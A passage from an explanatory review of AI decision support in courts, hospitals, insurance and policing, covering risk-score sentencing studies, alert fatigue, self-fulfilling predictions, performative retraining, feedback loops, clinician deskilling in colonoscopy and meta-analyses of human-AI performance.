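| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation (simulated) |
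|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change overall, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. If the scores had helped judges choose the right people to imprison, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

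The researchers considered whether prison itself had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years. A better explanation is that judges were unwilling to imprison young people just because they were likely to reoffend. The scores may also have given judges little new information.

The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a White defendant than with a Black defendant with the same high score.

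Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, although the tool could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from criticism for leniency, much as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended.

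Whether the judges decided badly depends partly on the goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. A judge who considers young people less blameworthy could reasonably reject that trade-off. Giving White defendants more leniency than Black defendants with the same score is much harder to defend.

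*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) is less favourable to judges. It found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Stevenson and Doleac warn that what looks like a prediction error in such studies may be a difference in aims. This warning applies less to bail, where judges' main legal duty is to ensure that defendants appear in court and the public is safe. But Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to influence bail decisions too.

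### Alerts and time pressure

A doctor with the right aims may lack the time to act on a prediction. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, a study of five intensive care doctors, counted 17,953 decisions, most of them small, in 456 hours of work, or about one every 90 seconds.

Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts per shift, of which 5 are real, and a doctor must spend two minutes on each alert to tell whether it is real. A doctor with 80 minutes to spare can check 40 alerts and will find 2 of the 5 real problems on average. With a stricter tool that raises only 20 alerts, of which 4 are real, the doctor could check every alert in 40 minutes and find all 4 problems. The stricter tool detects one fewer problem, but the doctor using it finds twice as many and has 40 minutes left for other patients.

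Alert fatigue makes this worse. People who see many false or unimportant alerts get used to dismissing them, and may dismiss a real one without reading it even when they have time. With the first tool, the doctor learns from 19 out of 20 alerts that alerts are safe to ignore. The tool can leave patients worse off than they would be without it if the doctor would otherwise have spent that time on people who needed attention.

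Doctors can also stop using a tool that they have to open themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department. One unit had SHAKED, a decision support system built from several large language models. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the trial.

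Doctors also used the system less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for only about 29% four hours later. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue, though growing queues or a changing mix of patients could also contribute. The trial measured how often doctors opened the system, so it does not show that they ignored alerts. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the researchers detected no adverse events. The main risk is that a hospital relies on a system that doctors stop using when they are most tired.

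Time pressure can make people more likely to accept a recommendation when it appears automatically and rejecting it takes longer than accepting it. If an employee has five minutes per case and needs ten to justify an override, they can keep up only by following the model, even when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

### When discretion exists only on paper

Employers can put much more direct pressure on staff. Patients with private Medicare plans, and the estates of others who had them, sued the US insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients in a database of six million. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which cites an investigation by the news outlet STAT, alleges that UnitedHealth set targets for keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the length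 the tool projected. It also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, whether or not the patient needed more care.

If the target applied to each case, a 1% margin on a projected stay of 14 days would be about three hours. If it applied to the average across an employee's cases, the employee could approve an extra week for one patient, but would have to offset nearly all of it by cutting other patients' stays. Either way, an employee who correctly judged that several patients needed more time would have had a strong reason not to act on it.

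UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The complaint also claims that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. This does not follow, because by the complaint's own estimate only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they may have the strongest cases.

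The suit began in November 2023 and has not reached trial. In February 2025 a judge allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed (Clough, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, 2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the parties were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (Magistrate Judge Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

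If the allegations are true, the employees formally had discretion but could not use it in practice. To use discretion, people need enough time to examine the case and access to facts that the model lacks. They must also be able to depart from a recommendation when their own information justifies it, without a penalty so heavy that departing is never worthwhile. Kentucky's judges could use theirs, since they could override a recommendation with a few words and often did.

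Staff may follow a good model 98% of the time simply because they rarely know better, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they lack discretion. How their employer treats them when they override the model and turn out to be right is more revealing. If the employer disciplines them just as it disciplines employees whose overrides were wrong, the model is in effect making the decision, even if a person signs it.

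## How predictions change outcomes, data and users' skill

When people act on a model's predictions, they affect more than the case in front of them. Developers may train the next version of the model on the results, and users may become better or worse at judging cases on their own. These effects can build up over months or years. Ordinary accuracy checks can miss them and sometimes make a harmful model look successful.

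### When a harmful prediction comes true

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it leads people to act in ways that help it come true. Imagine a hospital that has always given radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients most likely to live another six months, and trains a model on its records to identify them. The model learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these patients benefit most from the treatment, because it works better on fast-growing tumours.

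This scenario comes from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 (still treated) |
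| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. At first, 100 survivors and 100 deaths make 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 3,600 correctly and ties on 4,800, for a total of 6,000. Under the new policy, 80 survivors and 120 deaths make 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and ties on 4,000, for a total of 6,800. The AUC rises because the hospital has widened the gap in death rates between the two score groups.

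Withdrawing radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worse outlook, would cause deaths and raise the AUC even if the treatment helped all patients equally. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this holds however accurate the model was on past patients. In their simulations, some models were harmful even when treatment effects were of ordinary size, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

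Doctors do use predictions in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. But the argument rests on proofs and simulations, which do not show that this score or any other has harmed patients.

### Why falling accuracy can be good news

A model can also become less accurate because people use it to prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that, without preventive drugs, 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors then use a model to find the first group and prescribe drugs that cut its risk to 15%. This prevents 25 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar risks. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

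To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital needs to know whom it treated before and whom it treats now:

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

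The heart attack example belongs in the first row and the cancer example in the last. The table assumes two groups of patients, a stable mix of the two, and a hospital that used to treat both groups alike. Real hospitals rarely meet these assumptions, so the table is more useful as a warning against relying on AUC alone than as a test for harm.

A calibration check, by contrast, would reveal that something had changed. In the cancer example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do under the new policy. In the heart attack example, the model predicts a risk of 40%, but the actual risk is 15%. More deaths than predicted suggest harm, and fewer heart attacks than predicted suggest benefit, but a change in the patients or in other parts of their care could also cause these differences.

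Stable calibration can therefore be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on past patients and stays so once doctors use it, then in each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. The proof covers a model that distinguishes two groups. In a larger model, a change in treatment may help some patients and harm others with the same score, and the two effects could cancel out. The result also does not apply to models that predict a separate risk for each treatment, since these can stay calibrated while doctors change who gets which treatment.

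### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Developers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data. In the cancer example, the new records show that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so the retrained model predicts 20%. It is now well calibrated and has a higher AUC, and its lower prediction seems to justify withholding radiotherapy.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the word "performative" for predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. Their example is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. If θ stands for a model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, then retraining means

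next θ = the model with the smallest average error on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Its predictions then match the outcomes that its own use produces.

Suppose that a group of borrowers would default 14% of the time at the standard interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to raise interest enough to add 0.3 points to the actual risk:

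actual risk = 14% + 0.3 × predicted risk

A model trained before the bank varied its rates predicts that 14% of the borrowers will default. Once the bank acts on this prediction, 18.2% default. The retrained model predicts 18.2%, and the bank's response raises the actual risk to 19.5%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual risk both settle at 20%. The model is now calibrated, but the bank's response to its predictions accounts for 6 of the 20 percentage points.

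Retraining converges here because each change is less than a third of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Without these conditions, it may never converge.

The heart attack example shows how retraining can fail. Suppose doctors prescribe the drugs when the predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat the patients and their risk falls to 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, so doctors stop prescribing and the risk returns to 40%. No prediction for this group is stable, because any figure above 20% leads to a risk of 15%, and any other figure leads to one of 40%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions affect outcomes strongly,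 a stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

Even when retraining converges, the result may be bad for patients. Suppose the hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. A model trained while everyone received radiotherapy predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital treats them and 40% survive. A model trained after the hospital stopped treating these patients predicts 20%, so they stay untreated and 20% survive. Both models are stable under retraining because each one's predictions match the survival rates that result from using it.

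The model that leads to more deaths is also more accurate. Its average squared error for these patients is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the other model, because outcomes are easier to predict when 80% of patients die. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the smallest error on the data that results from its own use. Under squared error, the optimal model is therefore the one that leads to these patients going untreated.

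A related problem arises with chatbots, because developers may train new models on text that older models wrote. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), doing this repeatedly can narrow the range of a model's output or degrade it in other ways, which researchers call "model collapse". The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), which shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes a proof that retraining still converges if generated data make up a small enough part of the training data.

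### Runaway feedback in policing

Predictions can also change which outcomes enter the data. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, based on records of past crime. The records include crimes that officers discover on patrol, so where officers patrol affects which crimes are recorded.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, and an officer who spends a day in either one has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. By chance, the records start with 60 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second. Software then divides the officer's time in proportion to recorded crime. Over 1,000 days, the officer spends 600 in the first neighbourhood and finds about 60 crimes, and spends 400 in the second and finds about 40. The records now show about 120 and 80 crimes, which seems to confirm that the first neighbourhood has more crime, even though the rates are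 the same.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as draws from an urn in which each colour of ball stands for one of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and on the starting mix of balls, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. If one neighbourhood has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, the police eventually go only to the second, although it has just 52% of the crime.

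The researchers then simulated patrols in Oakland, California, starting from police records of drug crime and using survey-based estimates of actual drug use. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent officers to one area 56.7% of the time, but the urn model eventually sent them there every time. Giving residents' reports the same weight as officers' discoveries reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Predictions from PredPol, a commercial program, swung widely from one simulated year to the next and did not settle at the correct share.

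Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that officers visit often. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover elsewhere. In the example above, it would keep 40% of the 60 new crimes in the first neighbourhood and 60% of the 40 in the second, leaving 24 in each. With this correction, both the urn model and PredPol came close to the right split.

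This evidence and the earlier work by Lum and Isaac on which it builds both come from simulations. The simulations show that such software can produce a runaway loop, but not whether one occurred in a real city. They also assume that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If so, the loop would remain but the correction might fail.

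In decision support, people can weaken such a loop by sometimes acting against the prediction. An officer who patrols a neighbourhood with a low score, or a judge who releases someone with a high risk score, produces data that the software lacks.

### When users' decisions become training data

Many models learn from human judgements, such as radiologists' diagnoses. If an earlier model helped radiologists make those diagnoses, the new model may learn the earlier one's mistakes.

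Suppose that 100 patients have a disease and a model detects 80 of them. Working alone, doctors would find 15 of the other 20, but when the model reassures them, they find only 5. If they accept all 80 correct flags, the records list 85 patients with the disease and wrongly count 15 as healthy. A model trained on these records learns that the signs those 15 patients had are harmless. Testing the old model on the same records also makes it look better than it is, because it appears to have found 80 of 85 cases, or 94%, when it found 80 of 100.

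Some experimental evidence supports the first step of this loop. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 US clinicians each spend about eight hours marking symptoms, drugs and procedures in medical notes and matching each to one of over 400,000 standard terms. When the software had already filled in some marks, clinicians usually corrected wrong terms, but they were more likely to accept misplaced marks and added fewer of their own. They believed they were being thorough and did not notice the change.

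People usually do such work to produce training data. Levy and colleagues warn that if people rely too much on suggestions, developers will train a model on its own outputs, and it may become more confident in its mistakes. They did not retrain a model, so their experiment does not show how much worse a later one would get.

### How a model's bias can pass to its users

Using a model may change how people judge cases afterwards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves, often without realising it. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how people perceive AI and partly to AI's tendency to exaggerate the biases in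 its training data.

A model might exaggerate a bias in the human judgements it learns from. Suppose that staff label a certain kind of unclear case "high risk" 55% of the time. A model that has to give one answer for all such cases, and is scored on how often it matches the staff, does best by always answering "high risk", which turns a slight human tendency into a fixed rule. If new staff learn from the model and come to say "high risk" 70% of the time, and developers then train the model on their judgements, the original bias will be even harder to detect.

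Unlike overreliance, a shift in a person's own judgement may persist after they stop using the model. It also makes a second opinion from that person less independent than it seems. But these experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, so we can't assume that experienced doctors or judges would pick up a model's bias to the same degree.

### Does using AI make doctors less skilled?

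The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

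| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

In the later period, detection was 2.9 points higher with the AI on (the last row of the table) than with it off. It was still 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefits, because the comparison group no longer represents ordinary care if using AI makes doctors less attentive when it is off.

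The researchers suspect that doctors came to depend on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so other changes could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have been busier and more tired. According to the paper, however, Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for the diagnostic colonoscopies that the study counted. Doctors' total workload may therefore have risen less than the number of colonoscopies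 counted. But the centres also took more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, so part of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the drop among the men could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

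Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but an overlooked adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case. In reply to letters about the study, the Polish researchers described it as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

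### Later studies of colonoscopy

Later research has not confirmed the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

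| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss is possible. The AI did not help these doctors find more polyps, which may mean they never came to depend on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden a loss of skill.

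The Norwegian trial measured performance after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish one because doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI. It compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change. The study took place at a single centre and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Three years of experience could again have offset a loss of skill.

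The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent. The Polish result is a good reason to measure performance without AI, but it does not establish that AI makes experienced doctors permanently less skilled. All three studies also concern a single visual task, so they provide little evidence on whether using chatbots weakens diagnostic reasoning.

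### What users can learn from repeated use

Repeated use of decision support can also make people better at a task if they find out what happened and can see where they went wrong. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm selects. The doctor gives some tests the wrong weight at first, but gradually learns the correct weight of any test they keep using.

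| Test | Correct weight | Doctor's initial weight | Error if the doctor uses the test | Error if the doctor does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For the first patient, the algorithm should leave out test 1, although it is the most informative, because the doctor would overreact to it. The error, which is the average squared difference between the doctor's estimate and the truth, is 0.0925 with tests 2 and 3 and 0.2525 with all three. But a doctor who never sees test 1 never learns to interpret it. If one use is enough to learn a test's correct weight, showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. Without test 1, the error is 0.09 for every later patient. By the third patient, the error added up over patients is lower with all three tests.

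A designer who makes every decision as easy as possible may therefore prevent users from improving. Noti and colleagues add that relying on what the doctor already understands may still be best in an emergency. Their results are mathematical and assume that the doctor eventually learns the correct weights, which real users may not do. In Vinas and colleagues' study, physicians kept believing in meaningless labels after seeing patients recover.

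Feedback alone would not correct the mistake in the cancer example, because doctors who withhold radiotherapy see that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, as the model predicted. They would learn more by comparing these patients with similar patients who received it.

### Monitoring a model and its users

A hospital that uses a prediction model should monitor treatment and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. In the cancer example, AUC would improve, but results for each type of tumour would show that radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours had stopped and that survival had fallen from 40% to 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from US and European regulators focused mainly on predictive performance, which would not reliably reveal this kind of harm.

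Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction has the same weakness as the Polish study, because other things may have changed at the same time. A better comparison is between doctors with the model and doctors without it during the same period, ideally with the model assigned at random. In the example, the doctors without the model would still be giving radiotherapy to everyone, and twice as many of their patients with fast-growing tumours would survive.

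Keeping some cases unassisted also provides training data that the model has not influenced and a measure of users' own skill. Measuring skill this way takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need roughly 800 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. A doctor who performs 500 a year, a tenth of them without AI, would take about 16 years to perform 800 unassisted. Hospitals could pool results across doctors, or test individuals on recorded examinations in which experts have already marked the adenomas. Testing on recordings also avoids withholding a helpful tool from patients.

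Another option is to have users record their own judgement before they see the model's. In the example of the 100 patients with a disease, the developers could then train the next model on the 95 cases that doctors would have found without it, instead of the 85 they found with it. A log of these judgements would also show whether users were gradually moving towards the model's errors. But people may try less hard if they know advice is coming, as the mammography experiment suggests, so first judgements may understate what users can do alone. If users have already absorbed a bias, their first judgements also can't show whether it came from the model.

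Practice without the tool could help users keep their skills. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of "AI-off" work or simulation, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without AI. They argue that losing some skills is acceptable when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and doctors make good use of the time it saves. For example, doctors who no longer have to search every frame for growths could take more care to examine the whole bowel. The loss becomes dangerous if it includes skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. None of the colonoscopy studies tested how much practice without AI would prevent such a loss.

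## Testing whether decisions improve

A good test of decision support compares the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model on the same kinds of cases. It also has to measure the quality of decisions. Many claims of benefit rest on tests that omit one of these comparisons or measure something else.

### What to measure

The most direct measure of whether decisions improve is what happens to the people affected, such as whether patients recover. If outcomes take years to appear or depend mostly on luck, experts can rate the decisions instead, ideally without knowing who had help from AI.

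Neither the model's accuracy nor how often people agree with it is enough to show that decisions have improved. The radiologists described earlier gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and someone who follows every recommendation follows the bad ones too.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and raises a red alert if it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that managers tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. This rate shows whether clinicians act on the alerts, but it would also improve if they followed incorrect alerts.

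To find out whether AI Consult improved care, the researchers had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. But the physicians saw only the records, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so the same decision might get a better rating because the clinician documented it better.

The measured effect also depends on the rater. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, while ratings by the language model GPT-4.1 showed 22% fewer. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, from the same company, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured decisions that followed advice similar to its own output. Its ratings would then again measure agreement with the tool. The larger difference may also reflect more consistent rating, since random rating mistakes make two groups look more alike.

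### How the baseline changes the verdict

The result of the ALLIANCE trial (2026) can look like a success or a failure. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes how 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with help. One group used Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, and the other used conventional search tools. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed.

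| Baseline | Right without Prof. Valmed's help | Apparent effect of Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| The same physicians before consulting anything | 22.2% | +11.1 points |
| Physicians using conventional search tools | 35.0% | −1.7 points (could be chance) |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | None |

Physicians got 50% more cases right after consulting the tool, but the other group improved just as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, so the gain seems to come from looking things up, not from the AI. The company that sells the tool could still truthfully say that physicians improved by 50% after consulting it. The figure for the tool alone comes from ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*.

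The tool did save time. RheumNow reports that physicians who used it averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. This is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, although a trial of this size could miss a small loss of accuracy. The physicians who used the tool also rated its support more highly than the other group rated theirs, so satisfaction would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

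The trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is another example. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the chatbot made no clear difference to physicians' scores, and physicians using it scored 16 points lower than the chatbot alone.

The right baseline depends on the choice an organisation faces. If the law requires a judge to decide, the main question is whether the judge does better with the model than under normal working conditions, including any search engines, colleagues and older software the judge already uses. If the model could decide alone, the organisation also needs to know how well the model would do by itself.

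### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people alone, AI alone and people with AI performed. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

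| How people with AI compared with... | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
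| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The same experiments therefore show a fairly large gain against one baseline and a small loss against the other. When the AI alone performed better than people alone, people gained more than average from its help (a g of 0.74 compared with people alone) but still did worse than the AI alone, so the loss does not mean that AI made people's decisions worse.

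Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. An AI that is much more accurate than the person also leaves few errors for the person to correct.

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text, in creation tasks. With only 34 results for creation tasks, the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that this is because creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most decision tasks both the person and the AI worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to show that dividing the task this way works better.

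The average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool. Results differed far more between experiments than chance would explain, and the participants ranged from online workers to doctors. Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answers made no significant difference on average.

The baseline is also slightly biased against combinations, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. If people and AI were equally good and each score came from 100 participants, picking the higher score would raise the baseline by about 0.06 in units of g, which is too little to explain a shortfall of 0.23.

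A more serious limitation is that the experiments predate almost all of today's language models. If AI now beats people at more tasks, the pattern in the table suggests that assisted people will more often do worse than the AI alone, but the meta-analysis can't confirm this.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

People in these experiments had little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on outcomes.

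The table shows the average g compared with the better of people alone and AI alone, with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals:

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with better results mainly when the AI also gave explanations. A possible reason is that people need to see how their decisions turn out before they can tell which explanations to trust. This pattern could help account for the meta-analysis's finding that explanations made no difference overall, since most of the experiments with explanations had no feedback.

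The evidence is still limited. Both averages with feedback are compatible with zero, and only 24 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so results may have been better in the experiments with feedback for other reasons. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other factors in the meta-analysis, one at a time, but they agree that only new experiments can show whether feedback was the cause.

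The reanalysis does not overturn the original average, but it shows that the average mostly describes people using an unfamiliar tool for a short time without learning whether they were right. Some real users are always in that position, such as a person who asks a chatbot about a headache and never finds out the cause. Others, such as emergency doctors who see test results within hours, may learn much more. A trial should therefore last long enough for users to learn, and give them only the feedback they would get in normal use.

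### When outcomes are visible for only some decisions

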